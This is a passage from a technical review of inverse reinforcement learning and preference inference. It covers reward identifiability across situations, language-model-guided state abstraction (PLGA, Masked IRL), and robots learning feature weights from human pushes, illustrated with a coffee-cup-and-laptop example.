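This works because the same feature weights apply in both scenes. If the learner had a separate reward for every state, a table with a laptop and no person would consist of new states whose rewards could be anything. The calculation also assumes that the penalties for the laptop and the person are additive. Perhaps the demonstrator doesn't mind laptops or people on their own, but does not want to disturb someone at work. The model would then need another feature for the combination, and estimating its weight would require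 a further scene with the person alone. With additive penalties of 0.5, the demonstrator would take the detour around the person half the time. A very different rate would show that the model is wrong somewhere.

When the number of trips is limited, the choice of scene also affects precision. After 20 trips in each of the two scenes, the standard error of p_P is about 0.2, which is tolerable for a penalty of 0.5. Suppose instead that the owner had only shifted in their chair, so that the direct path passed near them for 3 steps and near the laptop for 4. Unlimited data from this pair of scenes would still identify both penalties. But the learner would have to infer p_P from the difference between two nearly equal advantages, and after 20 trips in each scene its standard error would be about 0.9. Cao and colleagues similarly say of their theorem that errors in the estimated policies and dynamics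 do little harm only if the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the answer. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for when the learner has to estimate the dynamics, because a small error in that estimate can change the apparent rank.

### Preferences that no change of situation reveals

Some variables, such as the weather outside the window, change regardless of what the demonstrator does. Rolland and colleagues proved that if the state contains such a variable, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. A demonstrator carrying a cup may love sunshine, but their route does not affect the weather. A reward for sunshine therefore adds the same amount to every route and does not affect which one they choose. This remains true if the climate differs between demonstrators.

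A machine that only carries coffee loses nothing if the demonstrations leave some of the reward undetermined, although one that could also open the blinds might. Rolland and colleagues therefore considered a weaker requirement than identifying the reward. Two situations generalise to a third if every reward that fits the demonstrators in the first two leads to optimal behaviour in the third. They showed that this holds exactly when a demonstrator in the third situation would add no information about the reward, and gave a rank condition for when this is the case.

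Researchers tested these results on simulated demonstrators. With 18 states, 5 actions and random dynamics, the rank was the required 35 (2 × 18 − 1) in all 100 trials. In a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes went astray, they recovered the reward up to a constant by changing how often this happened, or by changing only the discount factor. When they added wind that pushed the demonstrator one square in a random direction, the reward was no longer identifiable, as the theorem predicts. Observing demonstrators under different wind patterns still narrowed down the possible rewards, but after the fourth, more demonstrators added no information. The reward estimated from those four was visibly wrong, but a machine trained on it under a new wind pattern behaved as it would have with the true reward.

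Rolland and colleagues' last environment was a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its decisions. With 400 states, identification requires a rank of 799, but the matrix had a rank of only 552. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the rank rose to 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and they recovered the reward exactly. So a short list of correct features can make a reward identifiable when no number of extra demonstrators could. These experiments are convincing tests of the mathematics, but the simulated demonstrators followed the model perfectly. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not, and they extend their results to a wider family of choice models without claiming that people fit those either.

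### Situations that the learner chooses

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguities about the reward that no experiment can remove, such as an added constant or a change of scale, from those that remain only because the learner has not yet run the right experiment. They consider the first kind superficial, like the difference between quoting a price in cents and in dollars. To show that the second kind can always be removed, they imagine a learner that can change how the world works at will. It first offers the demonstrator choices between pairs of states, halving the candidates each time, until it has found the best and worst states. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the demonstrator is indifferent. Those odds show where the state lies between the two extremes. Each experiment tests all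 the states at once, so 100 states at a precision of one part in a thousand take about 24 experiments.

Amin and Singh concede that a learner can't realistically control what every action leads to. Rearranging a table, for example, won't make moving a cup trigger a lottery. In their simulations, the learner could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. Of the many methods they tried that used a single maze, even the best was off by more than 5, on average, on the square it estimated worst.

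Amin, Jiang and Singh found a more practical method. They split the reward into the person's part, which stays the same across tasks, and the task's part, which the learner knows. By changing the task's part, the learner can measure the person's part. Suppose the learner knows only that the person values the detour around the laptop between 0 and 10 more than going straight, and the true difference is 2. When the learner adds a bonus of 5 for going straight, the demonstrator goes straight. They also go straight for a bonus of 2.5 but take the detour when the bonus is 1.25, so three demonstrations have narrowed the range to between 1.25 and 2.5. The number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. However, the method assumes optimal choice, and with a noisily rational demonstrator the learner would have to repeat each bonus.

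A machine in someone's home cannot usually choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues let the machine act on its best guess, and the person demonstrates a task only when the machine does worse than the person would by more than a margin ε. The machine keeps a region of possible weights, uses the centre as its best guess, and discards about half the region after each mistake. With d features, normalised so that all quantities stay within fixed limits, it makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. For three features and a margin of 0.1, that is about 100 mistakes.

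The machine can meet this guarantee without ever learning the reward. If the laptop and its owner are together in every task, the machine can serve the demonstrator perfectly without learning which of them matters. It would learn this only by making a mistake in a task where one of them is missing.

### Sets of feasible rewards

A learner can keep the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, known as the feasible reward set, rather than pick one. In a single situation this set is often large. Each new situation has its own set, and the true reward must lie in all of them, so the learner keeps only the rewards that appear in every set.

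In the coffee table example, suppose the demonstrator chooses optimally, detouring when the laptop and the person are together but going straight past the laptop alone. The detour requires p_L + p_P to be at least 0.5, and the direct path requires p_L to be at most 0.5, so p_P is at least 0. The learner can conclude that the demonstrator does not enjoy passing near the person, but not that they mind it. This is less informative than the exact value of 0.5 obtained earlier, because that result used the noisily rational model, which converts choice frequencies into preference strengths.

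Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the assumption of optimal choice, without using a probability model, by assuming that each demonstrator's behaviour is within a known amount ε of the best possible. If each trip in the example may fall short of the best route by up to 1, the penalties need only sum to at least 0.25, and p_L may be as high as 0.75. Then p_P can be as low as −0.5, so the demonstrator might like the person's company.

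Kim and colleagues keep the environment fixed and add demonstrators of differing skill. A new demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. They proved that a new demonstrator always shrinks it if their error, ε, is smaller than the share of time they spend on state–action pairs nobody has used before, divided by the number of pairs already used. If earlier demonstrators used 20 pairs and the newcomer spends 40% of their time on others, the guarantee requires ε to be below 0.02, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs sum to 1. The result therefore covers imperfect demonstrators who try something new, but only if their error is small on that scale.

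They also proved that demonstrators who are all imperfect can together identify the rewards under which the best behaviour is optimal, if their demonstrations collectively show what is wrong with every other candidate. A method that fits a single reward by likelihood can fail on the same data, because it tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often. They construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL stays wrong by a fixed amount while the bound on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. But the constant reward always remains in the feasible set, so a learner that has to act needs another rule for choosing a reward from the set. Kim and colleagues mention Lazzati and Metelli's rule, which selects a reward at the set's centre.

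This inference depends on the declared ε. If the learner overestimates a demonstrator's skill, it may rule out the true reward, and later demonstrations cannot restore it.

### Did the reward stay the same?

Combining evidence from two situations makes sense only if one reward explains both. Economists depend on the same assumption when they look for something that changed people's opportunities but not their tastes. A rise in the price of petrol, for example, makes driving more expensive but presumably doesn't make people enjoy it less. Econometricians call the assumption that such a factor does not enter the reward an exclusion restriction. In the table example, the assumption is that moving the laptop changes which routes pass near it, but not how the demonstrator feels about laptops.

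Forecasts also need this assumption. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when economic policy does, so forecasts based on the old rules will fail. Rewards are useful for prediction because they are supposed to stay the same when policy changes. Rawat and Rust report that the tastes Gillingham and colleagues estimated in the Danish study of car taxes implied that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. If cheaper cars also made driving more fashionable, the estimated tastes would no longer be accurate.

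The data can sometimes show that the assumption of an unchanged reward is false. With 100 states and 4 actions, two situations give 400 equations, of which at most 199 are independent. The other 201 or more are consistency checks, and if the reward changed, the observed behaviour will probably fail some of them. Under the theorem of Cao and colleagues, either no single reward fits both situations or the learner recovers one up to a constant.

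The calculation with the laptop and its owner has no such protection, because it fits two penalties to two frequencies, and some pair of penalties will always fit. Suppose the demonstrator does not mind passing near people at all, but is more careful with a laptop while its owner is watching. The laptop's penalty is then 1 with the owner there and 0.5 without. The demonstrator still takes the detour 88% of the time with the owner there and 50% without, as before, so the learner wrongly concludes that they also keep their distance from people. The same error could arise if the demonstrator had come to care less about laptops by the time the owner went to lunch. A scene with the owner and no laptop would expose the mistake, because this demonstrator would take the detour only 12% of the time instead of the predicted 50%.

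## Comparing two scenes with the help of a language model

In the examples so far, the learner chose among a few hypotheses that someone had written beforehand, such as "avoids laptops" or "avoids clutter". With thirty objects on a table, there are too many possible preferences to list by hand. A language model can suggest which ones are plausible because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction (PLGA; Peng et al., 2024) uses a language model this way to explain why a person behaved differently in two scenes.

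### What matters according to the instruction

PLGA extends an earlier method, language-guided abstraction (LGA). *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced LGA for a learner that has a short instruction, a few demonstrations and a camera image full of objects, most of which are irrelevant.

LGA first lists the objects in the image and their colours. For each type of object and each colour, the language model GPT-4 then answers a yes-or-no question about whether it matters for the instruction. The simulator had 29 types of object and 81 colours or textures, which makes 110 questions. A program turns the answers into a mask, an image in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all others are 0. The learner clones the demonstrations using the mask in place of the camera image, and the policy never receives the instruction.

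GPT-4's general knowledge makes this more flexible than a fixed list. A policy trained on "bring me a tomato" and "bring me an apple" could also follow "bring me a fruit", because GPT-4 picked out the fruit and the resulting mask resembled those the policy was trained on. In 13 simulated tasks, policies trained on masks succeeded more often than policies cloned from raw images, at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50. The researchers also had 18 people choose the relevant features. Policies based on these lists also worked well, but writing a list by hand took significantly longer than correcting GPT-4's.

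On the coffee table, LGA leaves the laptop out of the mask because the instruction does not mention it, as in the earlier example with the can. The demonstrations then pair identical masks with two different paths, one straight and one curved. If there are equally many of each, the policy that minimises the average squared error follows a path halfway between them. If the detour swings out by 20 centimetres to clear the laptop, the learned path swings out by 10 and may carry the coffee over the keyboard.

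### From two demonstrations to a preference

PLGA treats such a conflict as a sign that the abstraction is missing something. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Sample two demonstrations of the same instruction.
2. Measure the distance between their trajectories, and continue only if it exceeds a threshold κ, which Peng and colleagues set at 0.2.
3. Compute the LGA abstraction of both starting scenes. If the two are equal, the instruction cannot explain the difference in behaviour, and an indicator Δ takes the value 1. Otherwise Δ is 0 and the abstraction stays as it is.
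4. If Δ = 1, prompt the language model with the features that the scenes share and the features in which they differ. It returns a list of candidate preferences with confidence scores that sum to 1.
5. Compute the entropy of these scores, which is higher the more evenly they are spread. If it is below 1.0, accept the candidate with the highest score. Otherwise, ask the person.
6. Repeat the yes-or-no questions of LGA with the preference added to the instruction.
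7. Train a policy on the new masks.

In the coffee cup example, the first scene is the clear table and the second has the laptop. LGA keeps only the cup in both. Its abstraction is a mask, so the two masks are equal only if the cup also starts in the same place. This excludes pairs where the path changed because the cup had moved. The language model might then return "keeps drinks away from electronics" with a score of 0.8. In step 6 the laptop counts as relevant, as would a drill or a phone. The laptop then appears in the mask, so the learner can associate it with the curved path.

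Step 5 keeps one preference and discards the rest. In principle, the learner should consider the abstraction for every candidate preference, weighted by that preference's probability. Peng and colleagues write down this sum, then replace it with the term for the most likely preference, which can change the answer. Suppose the scores are 0.46 for "avoids laptops", 0.44 for "avoids electronics" and 0.10 for "avoids clutter". A drill matters under the last two, whose scores total 0.54, so it probably matters. But PLGA keeps only "avoids laptops", which has the highest single score, and removes the drill.

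Whether the learner accepts that answer or asks the person depends on whether entropy is measured in bits or in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Peng and colleagues do not say which they use. The entropy of these scores is 1.37 bits, which is above the threshold, or 0.95 nats, which is below it. If two candidates tied, the entropy would be exactly 1 bit, and the learner would ask, or 0.69 nats, and it would pick one of the two without asking.

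### What the prompt leaves out

In the prompt, Peng and colleagues state that the person took different trajectories in the two scenes, but they do not describe either one. They left out the descriptions because movements are difficult to put into words automatically, and asking people to narrate every demonstration would be a burden. They list this as a limitation.

The three hypotheses from the earlier Bayesian example show how much evidence this discards. A demonstrator who avoids laptops takes different routes in the two scenes with a probability of 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. For a demonstrator with no preference about laptops, the probability is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%. Learning only that the routes differed multiplies the odds of "avoids laptops" by 3.8, compared with 7.4 for seeing the routes themselves. One pair of trips then raises the probability of "avoids laptops" from 0.10 to 0.30,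 rather than 0.45.

The indicator also doesn't show the direction of a preference. If the signs were reversed, the demonstrator would have a weight of +1 on both length and the laptop, and would wander around the table when it is clear but cut straight past the laptop when it is there. Their routes would also differ 79% of the time, and the prompt would be the same. This does little harm to PLGA, because the laptop belongs in the mask in both cases and the learner gets the direction from the demonstrations.

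The problem is more serious when the scenes differ in several objects. Suppose the second scene has a laptop and a vase of flowers, and the demonstrator swings wide of the flowers but passes close to the laptop. The path shows which object matters, but the prompt includes only the fact that both are new and that the behaviour changed. The language model has to choose on general plausibility, and will probably choose the laptop. The policy's input then includes the laptop, which didn't affect the path, and leaves out the flowers that did.

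### How PLGA performed

Peng and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4. Later models have long since surpassed it, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the test design still matters for judging the idea.

Their main experiment used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: picking something up, putting something down and sweeping one object into another. Each task had three hidden preferences. For example, the arm should pick up only ripe tomatoes, put objects down only on a stable surface, or sweep food around the stove if the stove is hot. A program generated 20 demonstrations for each preference, ten with the relevant feature in the scene and ten without it. The researchers also added an unrelated object, such as a flower beside the stove. They trained on only some of the cases each preference covered, such as red tomatoes, and tested on all of them, including dark red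 ones.

PLGA generally did better than LGA and than cloning from raw images, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences. Four is more than expected by chance, since nine tests at the 5% level produce about half a false positive on average. But each success rate came from just five test states, so one more success raises it by 20 percentage points. Peng and colleagues say that more trials may be needed and claim only soft support for their hypothesis.

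These results do not show that the change in behaviour caused the improvement. PLGA differs from LGA in both requesting a preference and using a pair of demonstrations, and no experiment tested these differences separately. The nine preferences were also deliberately generic. For example, most people sweep food around a hot stove, so GPT-4 might have suggested that preference from a description of the stove alone.

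The method relies on step 5 for preferences that vary from person to person. Peng and colleagues compared three tasks involving such preferences (someone's favourite food, their preferred dish for serving it and a particular object they avoid) with nine generic tasks. GPT-4's scores were more evenly spread for the three personal tasks, with significantly higher entropy (p = 0.005). Peng and colleagues then chose the threshold of 1.0 using the same twelve tasks, so its accuracy on new tasks is unknown.

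They also ran a study with 12 participants. Each participant read short background stories, such as having guests over for dinner, and described their preference in a sentence. In a second condition, they corrected a list of relevant features that the language model had drawn up. Participants rated their own performance about equally in both conditions, but found writing a sentence significantly less demanding and less frustrating. The researchers admit that this is unsurprising, because writing a sentence is easier than going through a long list.

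The policy results are more informative. Using each participant's corrected list as the standard, the researchers compared four methods: PLGA given the participant's own sentence, PLGA given GPT-4's best guess, plain LGA, and cloning. PLGA given the participant's sentence did best, and plain LGA was its strongest competitor. So for personal preferences, guessing seems to have been no better than ignoring them. No participant gave a demonstration, so the study tested the value of asking but not the inference from behaviour.

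In the last test, a person provided the demonstrations by steering Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot carried a can to a bin, walking across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. After training with PLGA, it walked around a laptop and across a pair of trousers, neither of which had appeared in the demonstrations. In a second task, it learned to use the recycling bin when there was one and the rubbish bin otherwise, and it did the same with a water bottle.

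The masks probably explain much of the success with the laptop. A mask records that an object matters but not what it is, so the drill and the laptop differ only in outline. Once the language model has classed both as electronics, a policy that avoids one is likely to treat the other the same way. Peng and colleagues say that the robot completed both tasks consistently, without giving counts, and trace most failures to the program that names the objects. They also decided in advance that the demonstrator avoids electronics, so the test shows that the steps can work together on a real robot, but not that they can find a preference the researchers did not already know.

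PLGA produces an abstraction but does not estimate feature weights. Peng and colleagues suggest combining a language model with reward learning. *Masked IRL* (2025) does this for a robot that hands over a mug near a laptop.

### Choosing a better question

When the scores are too evenly spread, PLGA asks the person an open question and takes the answer as final. It does not work out which question would be most useful. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) uses scores from a language model to predict how a person might answer each possible question and how each answer would change the probabilities. The learner can then pick its question much as the active methods described earlier pick a scene.

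*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) builds this skill into the language model by training it on records of a separate Bayesian program's conversations. The program chooses questions by their expected information gain. In one task, it estimates eight hidden weights that determine which films a person likes. It asks them to choose between pairs of films, then recommends a film they have not seen.

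### Newer models and several demonstrations

In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues ran the comparison that the PLGA experiments lacked, using much stronger models. They defined 290 household preferences and simulated a person acting on them in 50 scenes. In each test, a model received three earlier demonstrations, a new scene and a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple", and had to identify which preference applied. The demonstrations were unlabeled and contained several regularities, so the model also had to work out which one was relevant to the instruction. In a second condition, the model received only the scene and the instruction.

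The main experiments covered preferences about how a person handles and stores things, such as keeping fruit in the fridge, and about the order in which they do tasks, such as cleaning up after cooking. Some models received videos of the demonstrations, while others received an exact written log of the actions and the scene. The table gives the percentage of preferences that each of three models named correctly.

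| Model and input | Handling and storage, with demonstrations | Handling and storage, without | Order of tasks, with demonstrations | Order of tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, written log | 92.5 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, written log | 91.3 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 18.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, video | 63.3 | 31.9 | 52.1 | 14.3 |

The models clearly learned preferences about task order from behaviour. GPT-5.5 named four times as many of these preferences correctly with the demonstrations as without them. On handling and storage, it was right 82% of the time without any information about the person, so much of the 92.5% accuracy comes from knowledge of where people usually keep things. Xu and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on demonstrated behaviour and not on common sense, but only the results on task order strongly support this.

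A model also needs to recognize a preference when the scene changes. Gemini-3.1-Pro identified 68% of the preferences about order when the test took place in the same room as the demonstrations, but 52% in a new room. GPT-5.5, working from written logs, dropped from 87% to 78%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models working from video partly associate the preference with how the room looks. More demonstrations generally helped, but the gains shrank as the number rose from one to five.

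The researchers also measured how much it helps to write down the preference before acting, as PLGA does. For handling and storage, a correct plan had about 16 actions on average. Plans that GPT-5.5 made directly from the demonstrations needed 6.1 corrections, where a correction means adding, removing or replacing one action. The number fell to 2.4 when the model wrote down the preference before planning, and to 0.1 when the researchers supplied the true preference. So most of the errors that remained after the model wrote down a preference came from inferring the wrong one.

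A rule-based planner produced every demonstration, so the simulated person never forgot their preference or changed their mind, as a real person might. Xu and colleagues also chose the relevant demonstrations for the model, whereas a household robot would have to find them among months of recordings.

Preferences that can't be predicted from common sense are a harder test. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, compared several ways of telling a language model what a person wants. Their method, CLIPR, asks questions and turns the answers into written rules, such as "always serve drinks cold". Two of the alternatives use 10 or 11 examples of the person's choices instead. One gives the model the examples directly, and the other, TidyBot, first summarises them as rules. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions,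 averaged over four language models from 2025.

| What the model had | Kitchen requests | Tidying a house | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| Examples of the person's choices | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| Rules summarised from examples | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| Rules from a conversation (CLIPR) | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

Past choices were about as useful as a conversation in the kitchen task, but no use at all in the object-fetching task. The preferences in the fetching task were strict rankings within ten categories, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. Eleven examples amount to about one per category, which cannot reveal a whole ranking, and the rest cannot be inferred from a general principle. In a conversation, the person can state the order.

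CLIPR has some advantage in this comparison because it can also ask for clarification and revise its rules when its accuracy drops. The preferences in the table were also synthetic, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, simulated the person. In a separate study, 29 of 30 human participants agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests the updating itself with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who has hidden weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each round, the model sees which flight the user preferred. This is the inference from choices to feature weights described at the start, but here the language model does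 the whole calculation.

The original model, Gemma-2 9B, agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant only slightly more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Fine-tuning it on the flights users preferred raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning it instead on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, raised agreement to 84%. This is probably because the correct answer in an early round depends on preference weights that can't be known yet, while the assistant's recommendation reflects the evidence so far.

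Tsvilodub and colleagues also decoded estimates of the user's weights from the models' internal activity. The model trained on true answers contained more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. Gemma-2 9B is a small model from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### The typical preference instead of this person's

A language model's suggestions reflect what people tend to want. For most people and most objects, this lets a learner settle on a sensible preference after a single pair of demonstrations, but it can make the learner confident in the wrong preference when someone has unusual tastes. Peng and colleagues also point out that text from the internet does not represent human preferences worldwide, so the preferences a model suggests are typical of only some people.

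Suppose the demonstrator who takes a wide path around the flowers has hay fever. Before any demonstration, the language model gives "avoids the laptop" a score of 0.95 and "avoids the flowers" a score of 0.05. A change in behaviour when both objects appear is equally likely under either explanation, so observing it does not alter the scores. Their entropy is 0.29 bits (0.20 nats), far below the threshold of 1.0 in either unit, so the learner accepts the wrong preference without asking.

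Step 5 therefore protects people less well than it seems to. The entropy is high when people differ, as they do about favourite foods, and low when most people agree, even for someone who disagrees. The check by Peng and colleagues compared preferences that vary widely with preferences that nearly everyone shares, but it did not include anyone who disagreed with a widely shared one.

Describing the path would help. Suppose the learner knew that the demonstrator had passed close to the laptop to stay clear of the flowers, and that this route was better by 2 for someone who avoids flowers and worse by 2 for someone who avoids laptops. With β = 1, each such trip would multiply the odds that the demonstrator avoids flowers rather than laptops by 7.4. One trip would raise the probability of this from 5% to 28%, and a second to 74%. PLGA cannot accumulate evidence this way, because it handles each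 pair of demonstrations once and has no procedure for revising an accepted preference.

The figures from Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of how often newer models overcome a wrong first guess. GPT-5.5 was wrong about 18.0% of the preferences for handling and storage without demonstrations, and about 7.5% with them. The demonstrations therefore corrected at least 58% of the wrong guesses, and more if they also made some correct guesses wrong. The same calculation gives at least 73% for the order of tasks. These results are encouraging for three demonstrations, but they come from flawless demonstrators and exact written logs. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had to work from the videos, the corresponding lower bounds are 46% and 44%.

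PLGA could include the same comparison as a routine check. The learner would run the prompt again, describing the second scene but leaving out the statement that behaviour changed. If "avoids the laptop" gets the same score, the demonstrations have added nothing to the guess, and the learner has good reason to ask the person even though the entropy is low.

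## Corrections, detours and edits as evidence

A learner can also compare a single performance with what it had expected or proposed. For example, a robot arm can compare its planned path with the one it takes after someone pushes it aside, and a writing assistant can compare its draft with the version someone has edited.

### Pushing a robot off its plan

Robot arms that work near people usually yield to a push and then spring back to their planned path. Someone who thinks such an arm is carrying their mug too high has to keep pushing it down until the task ends. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a push is evidence that the robot has the wrong feature weights. Their robot updates its weights and changes the rest of the same trip, by repeating four steps as it moves:

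1. Plan the best path under the current weights.
2. If the person pushes, spread the push smoothly along the planned path while keeping both ends in place. This corrected path is an estimate of what the person wanted.
3. Change the weights from w to w + α(φ(corrected) − φ(planned)).
4. Plan again with the new weights.

A feature's weight goes up if the corrected path has more of that feature than the planned one, and down if it has less. The number α sets the size of the change.

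The rule comes from a version of the noisily rational model in which the person also dislikes effort. The probability of a corrected path is proportional to exp(w·φ(corrected) − c·d²), where d is its distance from the planned path and c is the cost of effort. Before any push, the robot's beliefs about the weights follow a normal distribution with variance α, centred on its initial guess w₀. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the normalising constant by its value at the planned path. After one push, the most probable weights are then those that maximise

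w·(φ(corrected) − φ(planned)) − |w − w₀|²/(2α)

Setting the slope to zero gives the rule in step 3. The effort term drops out because it does not contain w. The derivation also shows that α should be larger when the robot is less sure of its initial weights, so that it changes them more. In maximum-entropy IRL, the slope was the demonstrated feature total minus the model's expected total. Here the planned path's feature total replaces the expected total, so the robot does not have to consider every other path while someone is holding its arm.

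Suppose the robot begins with a weight of −1 on length and 0 on the laptop, and plans the direct path across the coffee table, which has feature totals of (10, 4). The demonstrator, whose own weights are −1 and −1, pushes it onto the detour, which has totals of (12, 0). The difference is (2, −4). With α = 0.25, the weights change by (0.5, −1), to (−0.5, −1).

The laptop weight is now correct, but the penalty on length has halved. The demonstrator accepted two extra steps to avoid the laptop, and the rule treated those steps as something they wanted. The error does no harm on the same table, where the detour is still the better route. Elsewhere, the robot would add up to 8 steps to a trip to avoid 4 steps near a laptop, while the demonstrator would add no more than 4. Two more corrections of the same size would raise the length weight to +0.5, and the robot would start to prefer long routes.

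Maximum-entropy IRL would also have shifted the length weight after this detour if that weight had not been fixed beforehand, so the approximation did not cause the shift.

### One feature at a time

A follow-up from 2018 changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes both versions. In the example, the push changed the laptop total by 4 and the length by 2, so the robot updates only the laptop weight and ends up with (−1, −1), which matches the demonstrator's weights.

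The researchers were mainly concerned with unintended corrections. It is hard to change only one aspect of how a seven-jointed robot arm moves, so someone who pushes it down towards the table may also tilt the cup by accident. If the robot updates every weight in response, it wrongly infers that the person likes tilted cups, and the person then has to correct that mistake.

The rule works only if the features have comparable scales. If each step is 5 centimetres long and the robot measures length in centimetres, the detour adds 10 to the length and removes only 4 steps near the laptop. The rule would then select length, raise its weight and leave the weight for the laptop feature unchanged. Losey and colleagues therefore normalise the features.

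Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight alone would alter its best path, and then find which of these alterations most resembles the push. That takes too long to do during a trip, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing one weight mainly affects the matching feature. This isn't quite true in the coffee cup example, because avoiding the laptop always makes the path longer.

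A simulated person lowered a cup towards the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. They had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both versions did equally well.

### Tests with people

Bajcsy and colleagues first compared their learning robot with one that returned to its original plan after each push. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. The three tasks were to make the arm keep the cup upright, keep it close to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path was closer to the desired one. They rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7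 for the other robot, but did not find it any more predictable. Only one weight needed correcting in each task, so the study could not show whether a push would wrongly change other weights.

A second study tested this with 12 people, who used both versions of the rule. When the cup's height and angle were both wrong, updating one weight at a time produced final weights closer to the correct ones and fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported having to undo less. But when only the height was wrong, updating one weight at a time left the final height significantly further from the target than updating every weight did. One possible reason is that the robot learned nothing about height from a push that tilted the cup more than it lowered it. Neither version significantly reduced the time or force that people needed.

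In both studies, the researchers chose the preference and showed participants the desired path, because they could not otherwise have measured the robot's error. The results are therefore good evidence that people can convey a preference by pushing the robot when they know exactly what they want, but weaker evidence about preferences that people have never put into words.

Both rules also treat each push as separate evidence, although some pushes only repair the effects of earlier ones. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets a series of pushes together. Mehta and Losey (2024) combine corrections with full demonstrations, for example to teach a robot arm to assemble a chair. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out a harder problem, which arises when none of the robot's features explains the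 push.

### A detour from the shortest path

When there is no plan to correct, the learner has to construct a reference trajectory. *Masked IRL* uses the shortest path between the start and end of the demonstration. A person guides a robot arm carrying a mug and gives a vague instruction such as "stay away". A language model receives the instruction, a description of the scene, and both paths, each written as positions at 21 moments. It must then complete the instruction to explain how the paths differ. If the demonstration passes further from a laptop than the shortest path does, the completed instruction might be "stay away from the laptop".

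This prompt, unlike PLGA's, includes the paths, so the model can identify which object affected the path and whether the person was avoiding or approaching it.

The language model next decides which parts of the state matter for the completed instruction. The state consists of 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the table, the laptop and the person. The resulting mask m has a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. A neural network then learns a reward r(s | ℓ) for each state s under an instruction ℓ. Its training combines maximum-entropy IRL with an extra penalty, the masking loss:

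L_mask = E[ Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ]

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its j-th number, and E is the average over the demonstrations and their instructions. If the j-th number matters, 1 − m_j is zero and there is no penalty. Otherwise, the network is penalized whenever the noise changes the reward.

The masking loss can settle the earlier case in which the laptop and its owner were always together. Penalties of 1 on the laptop and 0 on the person fit the demonstrations exactly as well as 0.5 on each. If the completed instruction mentions only the laptop, the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant. Moving only the person away from the cup raises the reward of that step by 0.5 if the penalties are 0.5 each, but doesn't change it if the whole penalty is on the laptop. The masking loss therefore favours putting the whole penalty on the laptop,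 even though the laptop and person are never apart in the demonstrations. The evidence for this comes from the language model, so a wrong completion would favour the wrong reward just as strongly.

With a penalty, the network can still use a number that the mask wrongly excludes if the demonstrations support it strongly enough. If the learner deleted the excluded numbers instead, a single mistake in the mask would make some preferences impossible to learn.

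The simulated experiments used five features: the mug's orientation and the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature could have a weight of +1, −1 or 0, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where all five are zero. The researchers trained their models on 40 of these preferences and fine-tuned them on 30 others. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the learned reward scored the better of two new paths higher.

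*Masked IRL* compared the masking loss with two baselines, one that deleted the numbers marked as irrelevant and an older method that gave the network the instruction but no mask. *Masked IRL* outperformed earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15%. The older method needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach a comparable win rate, and deletion needed up to 33% more. Deletion did well with perfect masks but poorly with those from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

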